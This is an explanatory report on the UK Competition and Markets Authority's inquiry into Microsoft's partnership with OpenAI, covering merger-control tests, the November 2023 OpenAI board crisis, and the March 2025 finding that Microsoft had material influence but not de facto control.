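# The UK competition authority's review of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership, closed in March 2025

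## Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and UK merger law before November 2023

On 5 March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as a merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not acquired "de facto control", which by then was the only change that could have given the CMA jurisdiction. It therefore did not rule on whether the partnership harmed competition in the UK.

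The full text, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), appeared on 15 April 2025 with many gaps, because the companies had asked the CMA to remove commercially confidential passages. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), lists the outcome as "found not to qualify", the label the CMA uses when it closes a case because there is no merger for it to review. The inquiry began on 8 December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. But much of the outcome followed from a 2002 statute and from what the CMA had chosen not to do in 2019 and February 2023.

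### The legal test

UK merger law can apply even when one company does not buy another. The CMA must establish that a "relevant merger situation" exists before it can act on a substantial lessening of competition, the harm that merger control exists to prevent. Section 23 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* and the sections around it set out the conditions for such a situation.

First, two or more enterprises must "cease to be distinct" by coming under common ownership or common control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. According to the CMA's December 2025 merger guidance, it need not make a profit and can operate on a not-for-profit basis. OpenAI's unusual structure was therefore no obstacle, and the CMA treated both companies as enterprises.

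The merger must also meet one of two tests of its size in the UK. In October 2023, the first required the enterprise changing hands to have a UK turnover above £70 million (the figure has since risen to £100 million). The second required the merger to create or enlarge a share of at least one quarter in the supply of some good or service, either in the UK as a whole or in a substantial part of it. The CMA has wide discretion in applying this share-of-supply test, because it decides how to describe the good or service and may measure the share by value, quantity, capacity, number of workers or anything else it considers appropriate. The CMA never decided whether the Microsoft partnership met either test, and it removed OpenAI's UK revenue from the published decision.

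The last condition is that the CMA must make a "reference", which sends a completed merger for in-depth investigation, within four months. Under section 24 of the Act, the four months normally run from the date of the merger. If the merger took place without publicity and without the CMA's knowledge, they run from the day the material facts became public or reached the CMA, whichever came first. Facts count as public once they are "generally known or readily ascertainable", and notice to the CMA need not be in writing.

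The CMA and the companies can agree to extend the period by up to 20 working days under section 25, which Better Regulation's *Extension of time-limits* reproduces. The CMA can also extend it if a company fails to comply with a formal demand for information. The start of the period can be disputed. Mondaq's *Into The Foreground* describes a 2019 case in which the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to merger decisions, had to decide whether the period began with a *Financial Times* article of 25 February or a letter that reached the CMA on 1 March. The tribunal chose the letter because the article had not disclosed all the material facts.

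### Three levels of control

The OpenAI case depended almost entirely on the meaning of "control", which the *Enterprise Act 2002* uses broadly. Under section 26, the CMA may treat someone as controlling a business even if they can only "materially influence" its policy. Policy here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and reach commercial goals. The Act recognises three levels of control.

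- **Material influence** is the lowest. The holder can affect the company's policy to a significant degree but cannot decide it. A holding of more than 25% of the votes will usually be enough, since it lets the holder block the special resolutions that major decisions often require.
- **De facto control** is the ability to determine the company's policy in practice without owning a controlling interest. A shareholder who in practice commands more than half of the votes actually cast at meetings would probably have it.
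- **De jure control** is a controlling interest in law, usually more than half of the voting rights.

When assessing material influence, the CMA considers board seats and commercial agreements as well as votes. An agreement may make the target dependent on the acquirer, for example if the target buys all of an essential input from the acquirer, which could threaten to cut off supply. Such dependence counts only if it gives the acquirer a say over the target's strategic commercial decisions. Ordinary minority investor protections are unlikely to count. The CMA needs to show only that the acquirer is able to use its influence, not that it has done so.

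A move from one level to a higher one counts as a new merger. The Act's official explanatory notes, *Enterprise Act 2002, Commentary on Sections* (2002), state that the authorities can investigate at any of the three levels if an acquirer reaches them at different times. In 2013, for example, the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, reviewed Coca-Cola's move from a partial stake to full control of Fresh Trading, the maker of Innocent smoothies. Such cases can still meet the share-of-supply test, which requires an increase in share, because the law lets the CMA treat an acquirer that already had influence over the target as bringing it under its control anew.

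Each level also covers a range. An investor with material influence may have only a little of it, or a great deal without being able to decide policy. An investor can therefore put in ten times as much money, and gain real influence by doing so, without creating a new merger in the legal sense. The CMA acknowledged in its decision that there is no "bright line" between a high degree of material influence and de facto control, which was the most consequential boundary in the case.

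### The partnership as it stood in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In March 2019 the non-profit, which the CMA calls OpenAI Nonprofit, set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the CMA calls OpenAI. It did this to raise money, mainly for compute, the specialised computing capacity needed to train and run large AI models. OpenAI's announcement that month described the subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and any returns beyond that belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

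Microsoft made three investments in OpenAI under successive agreements. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies that each investment combined money with technology (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman day 9*, 2026). The first, of $1 billion, came in July 2019. The second followed in March 2021; the CMA removed the amount from its decision. The third, of $10 billion, came in January 2023, with a new commercial agreement lasting about eight years. Fortune (2023), citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that much of its value would be provided as computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rather than as cash. The CMA put the total of the three investments at $13 billion, which made Microsoft OpenAI's largest investor.

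Microsoft's returns were capped, but the cap was generous. Planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's report from the same trial, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* adds that the target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. These figures show how much Microsoft stood to gain, but they are little evidence of control, because a claim on a company's profits does not in itself let the holder shape its policy.

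Formally, Microsoft had little say in how OpenAI was run. The 2023 agreement left strategic direction and day-to-day management to a company wholly owned by OpenAI Nonprofit, and it restricted investors' votes to typical financial protections. Microsoft held one further right, but the CMA redacted its description from the published text. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to OpenAI Nonprofit's board. Microsoft never did so, and the 2023 agreements, which accompanied its largest investment up to that point, did not include that right.

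Microsoft's unused right to appoint a director is still relevant to whether it had material influence over OpenAI in 2019. According to the explanatory notes, the authorities had treated the ability to appoint a director as sufficient for material influence under the previous merger law. Current CMA guidance takes such a right into account even if nobody has exercised it, but under the same guidance a single board seat is unlikely to be enough without other factors. The CMA based its view of 2019 on other factors: the size of the investment, the supply of compute, and the close commercial and practical ties between the companies.

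OpenAI depended on Microsoft most clearly for computing power. Training foundation models, the large AI models on which many products can be built, in practice requires large numbers of specialised chips networked together in data centres. The 2023 agreement required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy the capacity. Microsoft was also the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's other work, from research to commercial products, until the two companies loosened the arrangement in January 2025.

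Microsoft also had influence through its exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The licence had two main exceptions. OpenAI kept identical rights for itself, and the licence did not cover certain technology, including anything relating to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI had described AGI as a system able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and to master more fields than any one human. The two companies also shared revenue from commercial use of the technology.

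The right to sell that technology had changed over time. Under the 2019 agreements, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising what the partnership produced, although OpenAI's public announcement had called it only the "preferred partner" for this. The 2021 agreements gave OpenAI some commercial rights of its own, but the CMA redacted their extent from its published decision. When Microsoft (2023) announced the third investment, it wrote that each side could now "independently commercialize" the results. However, OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, and the CMA found several other restrictions, most of which it also redacted. OpenAI kept the choice of which models to develop and what research to pursue.

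### Why the CMA did not act in 2019 or in February 2023

The CMA's mergers intelligence function looks for deals that may merit investigation, and in 2019 it decided that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did not. The CMA later gave two reasons in a footnote to its 2025 decision: the AI sector was at a much earlier stage, and OpenAI was not commercialising any products or services in the UK. The second reason also has some legal force, because a company that sells nothing in the UK cannot pass a turnover test at any threshold. The CMA would have had to rely on the share-of-supply test, in a market that barely existed. The choice is easy to understand given that OpenAI in 2019 employed around 100 people and had said it was concentrating on technology, not products.

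By early 2023 both reasons were weaker. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products and offering them to Azure customers. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA's intelligence team a briefing note about the new agreements. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time on a legal ground. It reasoned that Microsoft had probably been able to materially influence OpenAI's commercial policy since July 2019, and that the 2023 agreements had not changed its level of control, so the $10 billion investment had not created a new merger.

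That left the original 2019 merger, which the CMA was too late to review. The CMA did not say which day it counted the four months from, but the known dates give these possibilities.

| Possible starting point | Date | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces the first investment | 22 July 2019 | 22 November 2019 |
| Both companies announce the third investment | 23 January 2023 | 23 May 2023 |
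| Microsoft sends its briefing note to the CMA | 1 February 2023 | 1 June 2023 |

The first row is the natural reading, and the law firm Macfarlanes seems to share it. *Open and shut?*, the firm's commentary on the decision, describes the period for reviewing the 2019 acquisition as having "long since expired". It would make little difference to argue that the 2019 announcement left out material facts, such as the right to appoint a director, and so did not start the period under the tribunal's approach. If the briefing note contained those facts, the period ended on 1 June 2023, or around the end of that month with the longest agreed extension. The CMA opened its inquiry more than five months after the later date.

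The CMA also could not have treated the three investments as a single event on the date of the last one. Section 27 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* allows this for successive events only if they occur within two years and each one itself made the enterprises cease to be distinct. The investments of July 2019 and January 2023 were three and a half years apart, and in the CMA's view the later agreements had not changed the level of control.

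The CMA could still review a rise from material influence to de facto control, which would count as a new merger with its own four-month period. But if the January 2023 agreements had given Microsoft de facto control, the time to challenge them would also have run out by that summer, because the companies had announced the deal and Microsoft had briefed the CMA on it. The CMA therefore needed a later change, or one whose material facts had not yet come to light, and Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 gave it a reason to look for one. It is uncertain whether a reference in March 2025 would still have been in time for such a change. The CMA did not have to decide this once it had found that Microsoft lacked de facto control.

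## The inquiry, from the OpenAI board crisis to early 2025

### The board crisis of November 2023

At the start of November 2023, the board of OpenAI Nonprofit had six members. They were OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman as a director. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before it became public.

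The CMA was interested in Microsoft's response. Late on 19 November, California time, Satya Nadella announced that Microsoft had hired Altman to lead a new subsidiary, an AI research lab. The next day OpenAI's staff published a petition to the board, which 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces part of the text. The staff threatened to join the new subsidiary unless all the directors resigned, two new lead independent directors replaced them, and Altman and Brockman returned. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever, a board member, also signed.

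That assurance made the threat much more credible, because the staff could leave together and keep working under the same people. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly confirmed the offer on the morning of 21 November. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers would join it.

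The changes took effect on 29 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Sutskever left, and Altman did not at first regain his seat. In messages to staff that OpenAI published the same day, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for being "ready to welcome all of us" if the attempt to return had failed. Altman and Taylor, the new chair, both welcomed the addition of a non-voting Microsoft observer to the board.

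In a text thread from that November, Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also discussed candidates for the new board with Altman. GeekWire described the thread, which was an exhibit at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Scott responded to the suggestion of Diane Greene, the former Google Cloud chief, with a "strong, strong no". The texts show that Microsoft expressed firm preferences, but not that it could impose them. The CMA later found that Microsoft's role in choosing the board had not been decisive.

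### How the CMA opened the case

The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, nine days after the new board took over. To do so, it needed only a "reasonable chance" that the case would meet the test for an in-depth investigation. It thought that Microsoft might have played an important part in Altman's return, that this might reflect greater control over OpenAI, and that greater control might harm competition in the UK.

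The CMA began with a public call for comments, open until 3 January 2024. It asked interested parties whether the partnership, including the recent events, had created a relevant merger situation and, if so, how it could affect competition in the UK. The CMA described the call as a first step in gathering information "in advance of any decision to launch a phase 1 investigation", the first formal stage of a merger review.

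The CMA's case page dates the launch of the formal merger inquiry to 4 March 2025 and the decision to the following day. Nearly all of the fifteen months therefore fell in the pre-notification period. SCL's *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) explains that the CMA uses this period to collect the information it will need for a formal review. The CMA sent both companies several rounds of formal demands for information and read internal documents going back to the negotiations before the 2023 agreements.

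### The harms that the CMA feared

The CMA's main worry was that Microsoft could use control over OpenAI to keep the best models from its competitors. Many people in the industry regarded OpenAI as the leading developer of foundation models. Microsoft was already strong in several markets where such models were becoming useful, including cloud services, office software and desktop operating systems, and it had quickly built OpenAI's technology into its products under the name Copilot. Without access to OpenAI's models, rival cloud providers might lose customers to Azure, and rival office software might fall behind Microsoft's.

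For cloud services, the argument depended on customers choosing a provider partly for its models, and the CMA's own evidence on this was mixed. In January 2025, its separate investigation of the cloud market provisionally found that customers rated OpenAI's models the best available. It also found that access to models did not yet strongly influence their choice of cloud provider, and that its future importance was uncertain. The CMA cited both findings in its decision on the partnership, the second in a footnote.

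The CMA was also concerned about the market for accelerated compute, in which suppliers rent out large networks of specialised AI chips. It had provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google held strong positions there. OpenAI mattered as a buyer because few companies needed so much capacity. A rival supplier that could never win OpenAI's business would have less reason to build at that scale, although the CMA did not spell this out. It wrote only that OpenAI could be an important customer and that the partnership might therefore affect competition.

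The two companies also competed directly. Microsoft developed its own models, such as the Turing and Phi families, distributed models through Azure, and offered Copilot chatbots alongside OpenAI's ChatGPT. Greater control over OpenAI could have weakened its reasons to compete in all three areas.

The CMA did not treat partnerships of this kind as harmful in themselves, and acknowledged that they could give developers scarce inputs and bring models to market sooner. Because it never reached the question of harm, it published no assessment testing these concerns against evidence from rivals or customers. The law firm Weil doubts that the concerns could have withstood scrutiny, given how many developers were competing and innovating. That is a reasonable point about models, but a weaker answer to the concern about compute, where the CMA was looking at three large suppliers.

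### Four other AI cases and three foreign authorities

During 2024 the CMA looked at four more deals between large technology companies and AI developers. In April it called for comments on Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, on Amazon's with Anthropic, and on Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi. It sent its first enquiry letter about Google's partnership with Anthropic in June. Weil summarises the outcomes, which depended on different points of law.

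- **Microsoft/Mistral AI.** The CMA had no jurisdiction, because Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral. The CMA used the case to explain when a commercial agreement could confer such influence, for example when an exclusive supply contract locks a developer in or limits how it can sell its technology.
- **Microsoft/Inflection AI.** This was the only one of the four in which the CMA had jurisdiction. Microsoft had taken on the co-founders and most of the employees, along with know-how and a non-exclusive licence, and the CMA held that together these amounted to an enterprise. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor in chatbots or foundation models for its loss to matter.
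- **Alphabet/Anthropic.** The CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It relied mainly on the fact that Anthropic's agreements for compute and distribution were not exclusive.
- **Amazon/Anthropic.** The CMA again found that it had no jurisdiction. Weil reports that it restated its approach to material influence, but does not say whether that approach decided the case.

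On the factors that the CMA set out in the Mistral case, Microsoft had a stronger hold over OpenAI than over Mistral, given its exclusive compute supply and exclusive licence. Yet the CMA had to meet a higher legal test for OpenAI, the partnership with the closest ties, than for Mistral and Anthropic. In those two cases it could ask whether a large company had acquired material influence. It was too late to ask this about OpenAI, so the CMA had to look for de facto control. It had already found, during the Inflection case, that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI.

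The Google case also shows how flexible the four-month limit could be. The press widely reported Google's 2023 investments at the time, and the CMA wrote to the companies more than four months later. The CMA argued that it was still in time because the companies had signed a new version of an unpublished side letter in August 2024. It made no such argument about Microsoft's original influence over OpenAI.

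Three foreign authorities examined the Microsoft partnership under their own rules. The German Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, published two days before Altman's dismissal, dated Microsoft's influence to 2019, or 2021 at the latest. It found no duty to notify, because OpenAI had had no substantial activities in Germany until 2023 and the link between the companies had not deepened since. The Bundeskartellamt would have to look again if Microsoft's influence grew, and the campaign group Article 19 (2024) told the CMA that the events at OpenAI appeared to have met this condition. EU merger law covers only deals that give lasting control, and the European Commission's *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024) announced that the Commission was checking whether it could review the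 investment. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, said in a speech that June, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces, that Microsoft had not acquired such control, but that the Commission was asking further questions about exclusivity clauses under antitrust law. That September, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, by three Commission officials (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), called the finding on control preliminary. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies in January 2024. A year later, its *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider, but took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

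### What Microsoft and OpenAI told the CMA

Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but it denied having de facto control. In a May 2024 submission, it argued that its investments and contractual rights did not give it control, and that the events of November 2023 and the way the partnership worked in practice had not changed this. It also denied that it controlled OpenAI by supplying OpenAI's compute or through its own industry expertise.

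Microsoft supported this with examples of OpenAI acting against its interests. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft described as aimed directly at its own business customers. In May 2024 OpenAI added features to ChatGPT that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. It also formed a partnership with Apple. These examples are good evidence that Microsoft did not dictate every product decision. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened if Microsoft had objected strongly, because a company that controls another may still let it do many things.

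The admission of material influence cost Microsoft little, because the CMA could no longer act on influence that dated from 2019.

OpenAI at first took a stronger line. In December 2023, and again in a May 2024 briefing paper, it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. It emphasised that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. This position was riskier than Microsoft's because, if Microsoft had held no influence before November 2023, any influence it gained that month could have counted as a new merger at the lowest of the three levels.

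On 23 September 2024 OpenAI gave the CMA a very different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs". The CMA redacted that description, the names of the inputs and the four more specific points that followed, so the published decision does not show how much power OpenAI attributed to Microsoft, or over what. The remaining text shows that two of the four points described the situation only as it stood at the time. OpenAI also gave examples of how Microsoft had used these "potential levers", and said it still wished to honour the bargain Microsoft had struck when it first invested.

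The change is significant because OpenAI knew the relationship from the inside and was contradicting its own earlier submissions. But neither company was a neutral witness. OpenAI was planning to restructure, and in October it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position over the restructuring to increase its influence. OpenAI could benefit in that negotiation from a regulator's interest in Microsoft. Its account may still have been accurate, and the CMA had internal documents to check it against.

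### What changed while the inquiry ran

The partnership changed between December 2023, when the CMA began to examine it, and the CMA's assessment in March 2025. Microsoft gave up its right to an observer on OpenAI Nonprofit's board in July 2024, about seven months after acquiring it. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new independent directors, and three more joined between June 2024 and January 2025: the retired general Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi. The board then had ten members, of whom only Altman was also an OpenAI executive.

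OpenAI also found other sources of money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including SoftBank, Nvidia and Thrive Capital, which put in more than $1 billion. A group of banks gave it a $4.4 billion revolving credit facility, which it could draw on and repay as needed. Microsoft took part in the funding round, but the CMA redacted the amount. FTC staff cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that put it at $750 million. If that figure is right, Microsoft supplied about 11% of the round, a far smaller role than in January 2023.

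In December 2024 OpenAI Nonprofit announced a plan to turn OpenAI into a public benefit corporation, a type of US company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI would then have ordinary shares instead of capped returns. The plan did not specify how large Microsoft's stake would be or what rights it would carry.

The most important changes concerned compute. The companies had to make further agreements beyond the supercomputers promised in 2023, for a reason the CMA redacted. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced new terms, under which OpenAI made another large commitment to buy Azure capacity and Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. Microsoft now had a right of first refusal over new capacity, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply.

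Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and model training. This made possible Stargate, a new company that OpenAI announced the same day. Stargate planned to invest an initial $100 billion in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX among its first funders.

The CMA had known for some time that the terms were changing. Its account of the changes cites answers that both companies gave in mid-October 2024, three months before the public announcement. The CMA connected the changes with OpenAI's demand for compute, and nothing in the published text shows that the companies made them because of the inquiry. But the changes helped Microsoft's case. On 13 January 2025, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft told the CMA that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute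 supplier in practice". The CMA redacted the rest of that sentence. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier of compute for OpenAI's API, through which other businesses build OpenAI's models into their own products.

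## The decision of March 2025 and its reasoning

The CMA notified the companies on 4 March 2025 that its formal merger inquiry had begun, and closed the case on 5 March. It published a summary of its reasons straight away and the full text on 15 April. The law normally gives the CMA 40 working days to decide whether to send a case for in-depth investigation, but under the CMA's merger guidance that period starts only after the CMA confirms that it has enough information. By the time it started that period in this case, it had been investigating for 15 months and had evidently reached its decision.

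To go further, the CMA only had to find that "it is or may be the case" that a relevant merger situation existed, a low threshold that did not require proof that Microsoft had de facto control. It decided that the evidence did not meet even this threshold. It had looked at three possible sources of control: Microsoft's investment and its place in OpenAI's governance, its supply of compute, and its rights over OpenAI's technology.

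### Investment and corporate governance

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI, but the CMA also considered its influence outside the contracts. Developing foundation models costs so much that a developer can come to depend on its main investor, who may then shape the developer's policy without any votes. Internal documents showed that Microsoft dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior management and used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

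The CMA gave two examples, one from before the companies signed the January 2023 agreements and the other from a strategy document that Microsoft's senior management prepared in August 2023. It redacted what Microsoft did in the first case and the options Microsoft considered in the second.

Court records from Elon Musk's lawsuit suggest how such influence could work. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati's notes from 2022 recorded $100 million in revenue as the goal that people inside OpenAI cited most. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft invested again. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business for corporate customers. An investor that sets such a condition is shaping strategy, although OpenAI could in principle have looked for money elsewhere.

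The CMA found that the October 2024 funding round and the bank credit had reduced OpenAI's financial dependence on Microsoft. It also noted that Microsoft no longer had a board observer and that OpenAI Nonprofit's board had grown to ten members, most of them independent. The new money is better evidence of limits on Microsoft's influence than the board changes are. The CMA wrote only that the larger board "may" mean more oversight, and it had attributed Microsoft's influence to its funding and its access to OpenAI's managers rather than the board. It concluded that this source gave Microsoft a high but limited degree of influence.

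### Microsoft's part in Altman's return

The CMA examined the documents on the events of November 2023, concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events", and made four findings.

The board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft or the partnership. It did not consult Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice before the announcement. This is consistent with GeekWire's account of the court records, in which Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

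At the time, Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI, who were in frequent discussions with the board. The CMA found only a very small number of direct contacts with the board, between one Microsoft executive and one director, and redacted both names.

The finding on Microsoft's support for Altman comes closest to an argument that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft hired Altman temporarily and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA accepted that he might not have returned without this help. The offer was serious. Within about a day of the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, and Microsoft put the cost of taking on the whole team at roughly $25 billion, according to GeekWire. But the CMA also found that OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition, and that Altman, the executives and the staff each played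 an important part in his return.

Once the board had agreed in principle to take Altman back, Microsoft had a say in the choice of new directors, but only through Altman. The CMA found that Microsoft's role was "not decisive" and redacted the sentence that followed.

Altman's texts with Microsoft's executives provide a partial check on this last finding. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board when Altman returned. GeekWire described the exchange as close to "a shadow veto". But Larry Summers joined even though Brad Smith had called him "too risky". Altman told the executives that he would accept Summers to save OpenAI, and asked whether they could live with it.

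Nadella testified at the 2026 trial that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reports. He had an interest in saying so, since Microsoft was a defendant. Even so, the Summers episode supports the CMA's decision. Microsoft had doubts about one of the three proposed directors when OpenAI most needed its help, yet the deal went ahead unchanged. The trial did not settle how much power Microsoft had, because the jury rejected Musk's claims on the ground that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

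### Compute

Supplying computing power gave Microsoft its clearest leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI's need for computing power grew rapidly, and for years it could buy only from Microsoft. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a way "to exert significant pressure" on OpenAI and could weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently.

The supporting evidence came from both companies. The CMA again cited the Microsoft strategy document of August 2023, as a sign of what Microsoft could do with the supply of compute, but redacted what that was. It also redacted one of Microsoft's practices but disclosed that the practice had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and services, and to work with some companies that used clouds other than Azure. OpenAI supplied evidence of several further kinds of pressure, and the CMA accepted that each was real.

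The looser terms of January 2025 counted against this, though the CMA called their limitations "important". The API business remained exclusive to Microsoft, and the CMA redacted its description of how much that business represented, so outsiders cannot tell how large the exclusive part still was. The CMA concluded that the new terms did reduce OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft and that this "may" reduce the pressure, but that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

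The published assessment does not cover Microsoft's own dependence on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella said at the trial that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and that it had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft would therefore harm its own products by withholding compute from OpenAI. This makes a complete cut-off less credible, but Microsoft could still use delays or hard bargaining to get its way.

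### Intellectual property and commercial rights

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and some of OpenAI's commercial plans were subject to consent provisions. Both companies described these provisions to the CMA in March 2024. The CMA redacted their description, but its next sentence begins with "However" and refers to "numerous instances" in the companies' internal documents of something also redacted. OpenAI later provided further evidence. The CMA then listed three cases.

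- **An abandoned collaboration.** In the first half of 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company, whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. The other company appears to have built its own product using OpenAI's API instead.
- **The Apple deal.** Also in the first half of 2023, Apple approached OpenAI about building ChatGPT features into its devices. The CMA redacted what happened next, but wrote that Microsoft ultimately "seems to have been content" for OpenAI to make its own deal with Apple.
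- **A dropped plan.** In the second half of 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the CMA redacted entirely.

The published text does not explain why the 2023 collaboration failed, so it does not establish that Microsoft blocked it. It does show that OpenAI thought it necessary or wise to raise the matter with Microsoft first. The Apple deal is also ambiguous. Microsoft had cited it as proof of OpenAI's independence, but the CMA listed it with evidence of Microsoft's influence. A deal that Microsoft was content with reveals little about what OpenAI could have done against Microsoft's wishes.

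On the other side, the CMA took into account "various other examples" of OpenAI selling its technology and developing models independently. Its footnote gives two examples from Microsoft, ChatGPT Enterprise and the Google Drive feature, and cites Microsoft's submissions and OpenAI's public announcements. The events are not in doubt, but the claim that OpenAI decided on the Google feature without Microsoft comes from Microsoft, and the CMA redacted the supporting detail.

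The CMA's finding on this source is itself incomplete. It found that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's ability to do something, and redacted what.

### Why a high degree of influence was not control

On the evidence as a whole, the CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives, and called this "a high degree of material influence". Under the CMA's guidance, de facto control would have required Microsoft to be able to determine OpenAI's policy "unilaterally".

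The CMA gave the use of vetoes as an example of influence that falls short of control. Under the 2019 agreement, certain major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, according to GeekWire. Microsoft could therefore stop OpenAI from changing its structure, merging or dissolving, but it could not use this power to make OpenAI choose a particular research programme, product or partner. A Microsoft executive later testified that the approval rights covered OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation.

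A company that needs another's agreement to restructure, buy compute and make certain deals may have few strategies left except those the other company likes. No "bright line" marks where such vetoes together become control, so the CMA relied on OpenAI's conduct. It named three areas in which OpenAI had acted independently and against Microsoft's interests: compute, new investors and business with third parties. Macfarlanes expects such examples to be an important part of the evidence in future cases.

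The examples of OpenAI's independence are less conclusive than they look. The published text contains no clear example of OpenAI acting despite Microsoft's objection, although the redacted passages may. OpenAI gained other compute suppliers because Microsoft agreed to new terms, Microsoft invested in the same funding round as the new investors, and it was apparently content with the Apple deal. The board's dismissal of Altman was a much clearer act of independence, but OpenAI reversed it within five days, with Microsoft's help.

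The CMA's conclusion is reasonable on the evidence it published. OpenAI chose its own models and research, competed with Microsoft for customers and reduced its dependence on Microsoft through negotiation. This makes it hard to argue that Microsoft alone decided OpenAI's policy. The CMA's case that Microsoft had never had such control is weaker.

### The question of timing

The CMA asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI. It found that Microsoft did not, and "therefore" that there had been no change of control. That conclusion does not follow, because Microsoft could have gained control in 2023 and lost it by early 2025.

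The law does not clearly exclude a temporary merger. According to the CMA's guidance, the Act sets no minimum duration for a merger, and even control that the buyer intends to hold only temporarily could in theory qualify. The CMA did not explain in the published text why it looked only at the present.

The decision contains mixed evidence about the earlier period. Its findings on November 2023 suggest that Microsoft could not dictate OpenAI's decisions even at the height of the crisis. But most of the dated evidence of pressure also comes from 2023 and 2024, before the new compute terms, and some of it predates the new funding. The CMA never stated whether Microsoft's position had amounted to de facto control before those changes.

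Judging the partnership as it stood at the time of the decision made practical sense. An in-depth investigation of control that Microsoft no longer had would have left the CMA little to remedy, and the four-month limit might have ruled out a case about 2023 anyway. The drawback was that the result depended on when the CMA chose to decide. Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed parts of the partnership in response to the inquiry. If so, they helped remove the CMA's grounds for acting.

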